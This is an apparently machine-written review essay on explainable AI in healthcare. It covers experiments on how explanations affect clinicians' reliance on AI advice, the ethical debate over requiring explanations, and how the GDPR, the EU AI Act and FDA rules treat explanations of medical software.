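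The format of a written explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how language models' explanations affect diagnoses in radiology. According to a news report, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the models. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

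Step-by-step reasoning can help radiologists even when it misdescribes how a model reached its answer, because they can compare each step with the image. If the text describes fluid around the lung and the X-ray shows none, the radiologist has grounds to reject the conclusion.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, draw the opposite conclusion about such text. They argue that the text makes a model look like a thinking expert, which encourages users to defer to the model, and they want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. They cite evidence that an explanation can create trust even if its content is random. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment of their own. Spitzer's results suggest that a complete ban would also lose some benefits, at least for radiologists who can check the text.

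Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation matters by replacing it with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test on 10 cases. The researchers shuffled the patient's features and their contributions to the recommended dose, checked that the result made no medical sense, and did not warn the clinicians. If clinicians accept a dose just as readily with a nonsensical explanation as with a real one, they aren't using the explanation to judge the dose. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but larger studies could include the same control.

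### Trust that people report and reliance that researchers observe

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to observe what people do with the system's advice, ideally by comparing people's decisions before and after seeing it.

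Clinicians' reported trust in a system is related to their reliance on it, but not closely enough for a questionnaire to replace observing how they use it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance, a correlation of no more than about 0.5. Both over-reliance and under-reliance occurred among dermatologists with unusually high or low trust.

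People's own accounts of explanations are no better a guide. Nagendran and colleagues, cited by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. In another study, mentioned by Kraft and colleagues, clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. If a hospital asks its doctors whether they trust a system too much, their answers may therefore be sincere but wrong.

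Even so, many evaluations measure only what people report. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten specialists to stage lung cancer with AI support and studied how different explanations affected their willingness to adopt the system. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had a language model explain charts from five explanation methods to 128 people. Perceived understanding rose by 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. Neither figure measures whether people understood the charts correctly or had good reason to trust the models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* surveyed 97 clinicians and found high trust in heat maps, but did not test what the clinicians did with them.

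According to reviews cited by Kraft and colleagues, only about 20% of evaluations in explainable AI include a user study, and only about 5% have real users perform their real tasks. The rest use automatic measures, substitute tasks or anecdotes.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found a similar shortage. They screened more than 8,000 unique papers and examined 274 about healthcare in detail. Of these, 84 had no user study, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 tested people without relevant knowledge, such as non-medical users judging breast cancer predictions. Only 82 papers met all the criteria. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues observe that most evaluations of explainable AI concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. If researchers measure understanding and trust by questionnaire,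 only performance shows whether people's decisions improved.

Their criteria also excluded 19 studies in which people simulated the AI. That is reasonable for a review of how real explanation methods work in practice, but simulated advice has an advantage in tests of reliance because researchers can choose when it is wrong. If a real system errs in 5% of cases, a doctor who sees 20 cases would get about one wrong prediction, too few to measure how that doctor responds to errors.

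*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* classified only eight of the imaging studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Those eight include the study of 35 neurosurgeons and the survey of 97 clinicians, so even a study with a low risk of bias may not measure decisions.

### Asking for the doctor's judgement first

In the dermatology experiments, people relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. HospiMedica reports that the findings support designs in which users commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's output. A doctor would record "admit" or "send home", see the 30%, and then confirm or change the decision. The hospital would also have a record of when the advice changed a decision.

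Kraft and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Buçinca and colleagues, who found that users often accepted even wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think. The after-action review from Oregon State University also uses the idea of making users stop and think.

Such designs take time, and users may dislike them. Kraft and colleagues tested one on eight sleep specialists, who look for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. The specialists either had AI support from the start or scored the recording first and then used the AI as a quality check. The AI was either opaque or came with explanations, which included its confidence, decision threshold and the recording channels that contributed most to each detection.

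When the specialists used the AI with explanations as a later check, their median score for detecting individual events was about 30% higher than with AI assistance without explanations. Checking later took longer than having the AI from the start, which most of the specialists preferred. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

The 30% improvement is promising but uncertain, because the study had only eight participants. The specialists saw all the explanations together, so the improvement might be due to the confidence figures alone. The main comparison also measured the specialists against the clinical standard used to train the AI, so agreeing with the AI tended to raise their scores. If that standard contains a systematic mistake, specialists who copied the mistake would appear to improve.

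### Other ways to use the advice

A system can also report how accurate it has been on similar patients. This would help the doctor decide when to rely on its advice, without explaining how the model reached it. If four-fifths of cases are typical, an overall accuracy of 80% could mean 90% on typical cases and 40% on unusual ones, and a doctor with an unusual patient needs to know the lower figure. The dermatology experiments suggest that such differences exist, because the AI outperformed people on subtle signs of disease, while people did better on images with atypical features or irrelevant objects.

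The clinicians in the melanoma experiment saw the AI's sensitivity and specificity in both assisted phases, so the results don't show what effect this information had. The figures were also the same for every image. Estimating accuracy for a particular kind of patient requires data on enough similar patients, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. If the system was right for 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be between 58% and 92%.

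A hospital could avoid giving doctors AI advice altogether. *Beyond AI advice* argues for collecting the human and AI judgements independently and combining them afterwards. Suppose a doctor and a system each get 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 68% of cases and be right in 94% of those. If another equally good doctor decides the remaining cases, overall accuracy is about 90%.

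In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because some cases are hard for everyone and the errors will overlap. But under this arrangement neither the system nor its explanation can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. The arrangement requires an extra doctor's time and gives the first doctor less control over the final decision, which matters if that doctor remains responsible for the patient.

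Conversational explanations still give the doctor advice but let the doctor ask questions about it. Barbu and colleagues compared a conversational assistant with an ordinary dashboard of charts and menus. Both interfaces used the same model of heart disease, a decision tree with an accuracy of about 80%. Both let users see Shapley values and counterfactuals, or change a patient's measurements and see the new prediction.

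The assistant uses a language model only to interpret the question and choose which of 20 functions to run. A separate program displays the results through fixed templates. The language model never receives the results, so it can't misreport a Shapley value. It can still misinterpret the question, but the user sees which functions it has chosen and can rephrase.

The five participants, who ranged from medical students to practising clinicians, did not clearly prefer either interface. They found the assistant easier to start with and its answers better focused on individual patients. The dashboard showed them information about one patient and about the whole model at the same time. All three participants interviewed recommended combining the two. The experiment tested how people used and understood the explanations, and five people are too few to show whether conversation would improve decisions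 about patients.

### When outcomes contradict the advice

Doctors might need fewer explanations if they could learn from experience when to ignore a system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this kind of learning in two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians saw no explanations, but they saw what happened to each patient.

The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless.

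At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | Physicians | "High sensitivity" patients treated | "Low sensitivity" patients treated | Rating for "high" | Rating for "low" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 105 | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | 118 | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

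The labels affected both what the physicians did and what they believed afterwards. In the first experiment, they withheld an effective drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the "high sensitivity" patients and concluded that it worked.

In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who considered it more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more often. Vinas and colleagues had expected them to. This is further evidence that researchers can't infer reliance from reported trust.

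The physicians may have learned so little partly because following the labels limited what they could observe. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. The ratings for this group in both experiments were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. That would explain why they overrated the drug, but not why they rated it lower for the other group.

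Small samples also make a single physician's experience unreliable. With about 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, chance could easily have produced a 14-point difference in recovery rates. But chance would not have favoured the same label on average across 105 physicians.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments differ from clinical work. The participants came from an online panel and reported their own profession. They knew nothing about the patients except the label, had only two options, and couldn't draw on any knowledge of the disease. They didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI, and doctors often have good reason to follow an established classification, so it may have been reasonable to trust the labels at first. Vinas and colleagues argue that the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries the physicians had seen.

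A hospital could find such an error by pooling the outcomes. The 105 physicians in the first experiment treated about 2,800 patients with one label and 1,750 with the other. With groups that large, the standard error of the difference between the recovery rates is about 1.4 percentage points, so an analyst would see that the labels made no real difference. Pooling works here only because many physicians sometimes ignored the labels. If all of them had treated every "high sensitivity" patient and no others, an analyst could not have learned from the pooled records that the drug worked just as well for the rest.

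## Whether medical systems should have to explain themselves

Explanations sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes make them worse, so better diagnosis alone can't justify requiring them everywhere. Supporters of a requirement also give other reasons. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* assesses the question against four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) examine arguments about informed consent, among others, in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*.

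Supporters of requiring explanations make at least four separate claims: that explanations let clinicians catch errors, let clinicians answer for their decisions, let patients consent to or contest those decisions, and help science. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, stress that different people need different kinds of interpretability. The four claims also call for different kinds.

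### Catching errors

To catch an error in one patient's risk estimate, a doctor needs a local explanation that is faithful to the model and refers to something the doctor can check. A post hoc explanation can meet these conditions. For example, suppose a doctor suspects that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples. If rerunning the network with a normal urea level lowers the estimate from 30% to 7.3%, the doctor knows that the test is worth repeating.

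In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) think explanations work better for patient records than for images. An entry such as glucose or body mass index has a clear meaning on its own, whereas a heat map doesn't show what the network recognised in the marked area. A doctor might see that the model treated certain laboratory results as harmless, find them worrying, and decide not to trust the prediction for that patient. Cinà and colleagues compare this to weighing conflicting tests, such as a CT scan that suggests an infection and normal blood markers for infection.

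Their example holds only if the explanation describes the model correctly. A Shapley value near zero does not prove that a laboratory result had no effect on the model's output, so a doctor who reads it that way could reject a good prediction.

Errors that affect a whole group of patients, such as the asthma pattern, are best found with a global explanation before the hospital uses the model. A readable model is the safest choice for finding them, because post hoc methods can miss a fault that nobody suspects.

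### Answering for a decision

Plass and colleagues want explanations to help pathologists take responsibility for decisions they make with AI support, especially when they disagree with the system. A doctor who has to defend a decision to a colleague or a court needs a medical reason. William Swartout, who worked on explanation in expert systems in the 1980s, held that a consultant program should both explain what it is doing and justify it by sound medical principles. A feature attribution explains what the system is doing but doesn't give a medical justification for it.

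A doctor who agrees with the model can usually justify the decision from the patient's condition. It is harder to justify following the model against one's own judgement, because the doctor can only point to evidence that the model is more often right about patients like this one. Doctors already rely on blood tests in this way without being able to describe the chemistry. So the argument from responsibility supports giving doctors validation results at least as strongly as it supports giving them explanations.

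When something goes wrong, a hospital also has to find out whether the model, the data or the doctor was at fault. To do this, it needs a record of the inputs, the software version and the output so that it can run the model again. A post hoc explanation of unknown fidelity could mislead investigators by attributing the result to a measurement that had little influence on it.

### Consent and complaint

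Patients need different information to consent to care than to complain about it. A patient deciding whether to go home with a predicted risk of 3% needs to know the risks, the alternatives, and how often the program has been wrong about similar patients. A list of Shapley values would add little, since patients already consent to anaesthetics without knowing how they work. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests at all.

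A patient who wants to contest a decision needs to know which data the model used and whether correct data would have changed the result. In its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for explanations that let people challenge AI decisions effectively. If a record wrongly shows that a patient came from a nursing home, the hospital can correct the entry and run the model again. The new result provides a counterfactual explanation, which is exact even if the model is opaque.

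However, some patients may object to the rule itself. If two patients need the last bed in intensive care and a program ranks them, the patient who loses has a strong claim to know the rule and to know that the hospital fixed it beforehand. An explanation produced after the ranking cannot provide that knowledge.

Some opponents of a general requirement for explanations make an exception where fair procedure matters. Babic and colleagues, whom HealthExec quotes, think the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare is overstated, but in such cases they would use interpretable models from the outset and accept some loss of accuracy as "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

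### Help for science

Medical researchers hope to learn something new from models. Plass and colleagues note that, to do this, the researchers would have to understand the causes behind the patterns a model has learned. That calls for a global explanation, which can be post hoc and even somewhat inaccurate because it only has to suggest a hypothesis worth testing.

Hypotheses suggested by a model still have to be tested by experiment. One model for predicting which patients would return to hospital associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk, but this does not tell a doctor how to keep anyone out of hospital. Researchers have good reason to study models for scientific insight, but that does little to justify regulators demanding an explanation for every prediction in every hospital.

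### The case for tested accuracy

The cocaine example comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who in 2019 made an influential case against a general requirement for explanations. London starts with the expectation that experts can explain what they do. Engineers who design a bridge can calculate the load on each part and say why they chose a certain material, because they know the relevant causes almost completely. People have counted medicine among skills of this kind since Aristotle.

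London thinks medicine does not belong there, because its knowledge of causes is still full of gaps. Doctors learned from experience that aspirin relieves pain and that lithium stabilises patients' moods. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

Where medicine did have explanations, they were often wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that this was false. Doctors treated advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants because of a theory about how drugs act. The treatment harmed patients. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many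 expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the control group and died more often. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each had a theory behind it.

Doctors' judgement is also partly opaque. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in clinical trials, so a doctor has to guess how age or another illness will change the effect of a treatment. It may be unclear what the guess rests on, or whether an equally good doctor would make the same one. London adds that people can usually rationalise a decision afterwards, but post hoc methods can do the same for a model's decisions, and neither account necessarily describes how the decision was made. If interpretability instead means that someone can step through every calculation, most human decisions aren't interpretable either.

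London therefore concludes that patients need systems that have been tested for accuracy. A less accurate diagnostic system misses more disease and sends more healthy people for further tests. Preferring simpler models without assurance that other benefits make up for the lower accuracy would, London writes, be "a lethal prejudice".

London proposes safeguards so that people do not have to trust developers. Regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which it has been shown to work, much as they specify which conditions a drug may treat. Developers should test it on data from varied settings to find out where its accuracy falls. Before hospitals adopt it, a trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits should continue after adoption.

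### The pneumonia case again

London also reinterprets the asthma pattern. Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often under the usual care, so a model that predicts this is correct. A hospital could even use such a model to find other patients who do badly under the usual care and might need more. But it would be a mistake to use it to decide who can safely go without treatment, because that can't be determined from the data. London concludes that one should work out which uses a data set can support and then test the model for exactly the intended use.

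This is right, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ. In the 1990s a readable rule revealed the problem without any loss of life, whereas accuracy tests on the same records would have missed it. The trial that London recommends would probably have revealed it too, but only after some asthmatics had been sent home because of the model's predictions.

Another of London's arguments applies even to readable models. A doctor who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes and try to treat patients accordingly, an error that opaque models don't encourage.

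### Whether an explanation can vouch for one decision

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, but their objection was to the limits of current explanation methods. They recommended thorough validation as a more direct way to achieve the goals people associate with explanations. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, these methods may help describe a model in general but not its output for a single patient, because users too often cannot tell whether an individual explanation makes sense and must rely on unsupported intuition.

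A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably take a red area over the lung as confirmation, and so become more confident without any independent evidence.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines, drew the same conclusion for X-rays. He calls the maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions" in The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark*. Yet some clinics already use them for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

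*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, which Ghassemi also co-wrote with many others, proposes verification in place of post hoc explanation. Qualified experts would follow agreed protocols to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and would certify its performance.

Verification shows how often a system has been right, but not whether it is right about the current patient, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If a program is right for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell from that figure which patients are in the other 10%. Ghassemi and colleagues may be correct that explanations can't show whether a particular decision is right, but verification has the same limit.

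### Replies to the critics

Cinà and colleagues answer both criticisms. They accept that explanations can be wrong and that users can misread them, but point out that researchers also misuse p-values, and nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests. They recommend training users and improving the methods. They assume, however, that the explanations bring a benefit worth protecting, which is the point in dispute.

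Their better argument is that London presents a false choice, because a hospital can demand thorough testing and still ask for an explanation. Explanations could make testing more efficient, because developers can discard a clinically implausible model before they spend money on a trial or expose patients to it. The asthma pattern supports this. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can soon become outdated.

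They also doubt the comparison with drugs, because medicine does not treat all its tools alike. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways the operator has to control. But an operator needs to know when the machine goes wrong, which is different from having an explanation of every image. The X-ray comparison therefore supports teaching doctors about a system's limits more than attaching a heat map to each result.

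Another reply is that a drug trial tests a stable product. A tablet has the same contents in every hospital, while a model's output also depends on the equipment and record-keeping that supply its inputs. Plass and colleagues report that a program trained on microscope slides from one laboratory can perform worse on slides from another, because laboratories stain tissue differently. An accuracy figure from a trial can therefore become outdated when a hospital buys a new scanner, even if the program hasn't changed.

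London would answer with continual auditing, which should work for common conditions. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the hospital learns the outcomes of 100 patients a month, the drop is about three times the standard error, so an audit would probably reveal it within a month or two. If the drop affects only a group with five patients a month, the hospital would need 20 months to gather the same amount of evidence. A doctor who sees a strange explanation for the system's output on one of those patients could report the problem much sooner. Cinà and colleagues have something like this in mind when they give individual users a part in monitoring.

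That works only if the explanation stays faithful under the new conditions. Plass and colleagues warn that the approximations behind post hoc explanations are valid only for certain tasks and domains. A new scanner could therefore make both the prediction and its explanation unreliable.

Cinà and colleagues mention that explanations can also disclose information about the patients in the training data, such as whether a particular person was among them. They think the need for explanations depends on how a system is used. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may need no explanation, while a program that predicts complications may need one if doctors are to judge the reasons for its predictions. They conclude that no criticism is decisive enough to justify abandoning the search for better methods. This is a much weaker claim than that the law should require the present ones.

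### How the arguments fare against the evidence

The experiments with clinicians count against the general claim that explanations help them catch errors. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not undo the harm from a biased model, and in the melanoma study they raised confidence but not accuracy. Annotations on brain scans, which readers could check for themselves, did help. A rule that image software must show where it found something therefore has more support than a rule that every system must give reasons.

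There is little evidence beyond such experiments. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* says that few prospective evaluations have tested whether explainability reduces errors or improves treatment. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, found that none of the studies using SHAP, LIME or similar methods had comprehensively validated the explanations with clinicians.

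The same experiments are also a problem for anyone who would rely on a model's tested accuracy, because patients are affected by the doctor's decision, and a doctor with a wrong prediction can do worse than a doctor with none. Validation on stored records measures only the model, while London's prospective trials would measure the doctor and model together, so the trials are essential to the proposal.

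An explanation is an intervention that needs testing by London's standard. It is plausible that doctors will decide better if they see reasons, but the theory that breast cancer surgery should remove as much tissue as possible was also plausible, and it was wrong. Legislators who want to require explanations in order to improve diagnosis should want trials first.

This objection does not apply to the claim about contesting decisions. Patients have an interest in knowing that a false entry in their record affected a decision, whether or not explanations make doctors more accurate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what purpose requiring explanations would serve, and European law has mostly been concerned with the rights of the person affected.

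### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It does not ban opaque systems, although Holzinger and colleagues had expected it to make them hard to use in business. Two of its articles are relevant to explanations, and both cover fewer medical decisions than people often think.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, which require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest,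 along with suitable safeguards.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what it does with their data. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, paragraph 1(h) of Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to an account of the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them.

The word "solely" excludes much of clinical decision support. If a doctor sees the 30%, examines the patient and decides on admission, the decision is not solely automated. If software sends every patient below 5% home and a doctor merely clicks to confirm, the decision may well be solely automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly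 on the score. It is not yet known how far this applies to hospitals, but if doctors rely too heavily on a system's advice, that advice could legally count as an automated decision.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these articles create a "right to explanation". The phrase is not in the articles. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals only help courts interpret a law and are not binding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* repeats the strong reading, that the GDPR enshrined such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people were entitled only to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision, and that this amounts to a right to explanation.

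The Court largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit insufficient. The Court ruled that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

The judgment also gives some indication of what counts as an explanation:

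- Handing over a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, is not enough, because the person could not understand it. A hospital could not comply by printing out a network's 14,901 parameters.
- It may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.
- A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

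The Court therefore did not require interpretable models, but the words "actually applied" suggest that fidelity to the model matters. A counterfactual obtained by running the real model would satisfy that wording more easily than a LIME explanation that fits the model badly.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those whose output a human reviews. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. "Where applicable", they must also describe how the system can help explain its output. This wording does not require every system to explain each prediction.

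Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also remain aware of automation bias. An explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept wrong advice could therefore undermine the oversight Article 14 requires, even if it appears to serve Article 13.

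Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part. The right concerns the decision more than the model, so a hospital might comply by describing how a nurse used the program's score, without explaining the score.

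But Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and most medical software is high-risk for a different reason. The Act has two routes:

- A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU laws cover and an outside body has to assess. Medical devices are on this list, and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment.
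- A system is high-risk under Annex III if its use is on a list of sensitive ones. In healthcare, these include sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding whether people are eligible for public healthcare services.

The pneumonia model would normally fall under the first route, so a patient would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the 30%. A program that decides who is seen first in an emergency department falls under the second. Even then, Article 86 applies only if no other EU law provides the right, and AlgoSoc considers it safe to assume that "other EU law" here means chiefly the GDPR.

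The two routes also have different start dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, which include medical devices. An emergency triage program that is also a medical device falls under both annexes, and the new wording does not settle which date applies.

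Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a hospital could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their developers change the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital that buys an opaque risk model in 2027 may therefore use it for years without Article 13 applying.

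The rules for medical devices could change again. The Commission can now limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework.

Plass and colleagues argue that device law already demands explanations for some systems. Developers of software that analyses tissue samples must prove scientifically that its output is linked to the disease, a requirement called scientific validity. Plass and colleagues consider this impossible for a black box. They would have a program that counts dividing cells mark each cell it counts, so that a pathologist can see that the result rests on those cells. This is a sensible design, but the regulation defines scientific validity as an association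 with a clinical condition or physiological state. A developer could argue, along the lines of London's reasoning, that good statistics prove an association without an explanation.

### The condition in US law

The United States has no general right to an explanation of this kind. Instead, an explanation can decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets the conditions:

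1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as those from a diagnostic test or a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient or other medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software for a decision about a patient.

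Under the first condition, a network that reads chest X-rays is a device no matter how well its output is explained. A pneumonia model that uses only the patient's record could qualify for the exemption if a doctor can review the basis for the 30%.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the fourth, it recommends describing in plain language the software's purpose, intended users and patients, required data, underlying logic or method, and validation results. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing values. The agency is stricter about urgent decisions, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time for a review.

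The revision relaxed a different part of the 2022 guidance, which had treated software that gives a single specific answer as a device. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Much of what the guidance recommends is documentation about the model as a whole. A doctor who reads that a neural network was trained on data from 14,199 patients and reached a certain AUC still can't review the basis of a 30% estimate for one patient. A developer could add Shapley values, but neither the statute nor the guidance sets a minimum for how accurately an explanation must reflect the model's computation. If the explanation is inaccurate, the doctor isn't reviewing the real basis of the recommendation.

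A program that fails the fourth condition is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, and its developer must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective unless the agency exempts it or declines to enforce the rules. The FDA has authorised opaque systems on evidence of their performance. One of them, authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and London cites the trial of that program as a model for testing such systems.

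American law lets some developers choose between making a recommendation reviewable and proving to the regulator that the software works. Under European law, even a readable pneumonia model is a medical device, so its developer has to show that it performs well and, from August 2028, comply with Articles 13 and 14.
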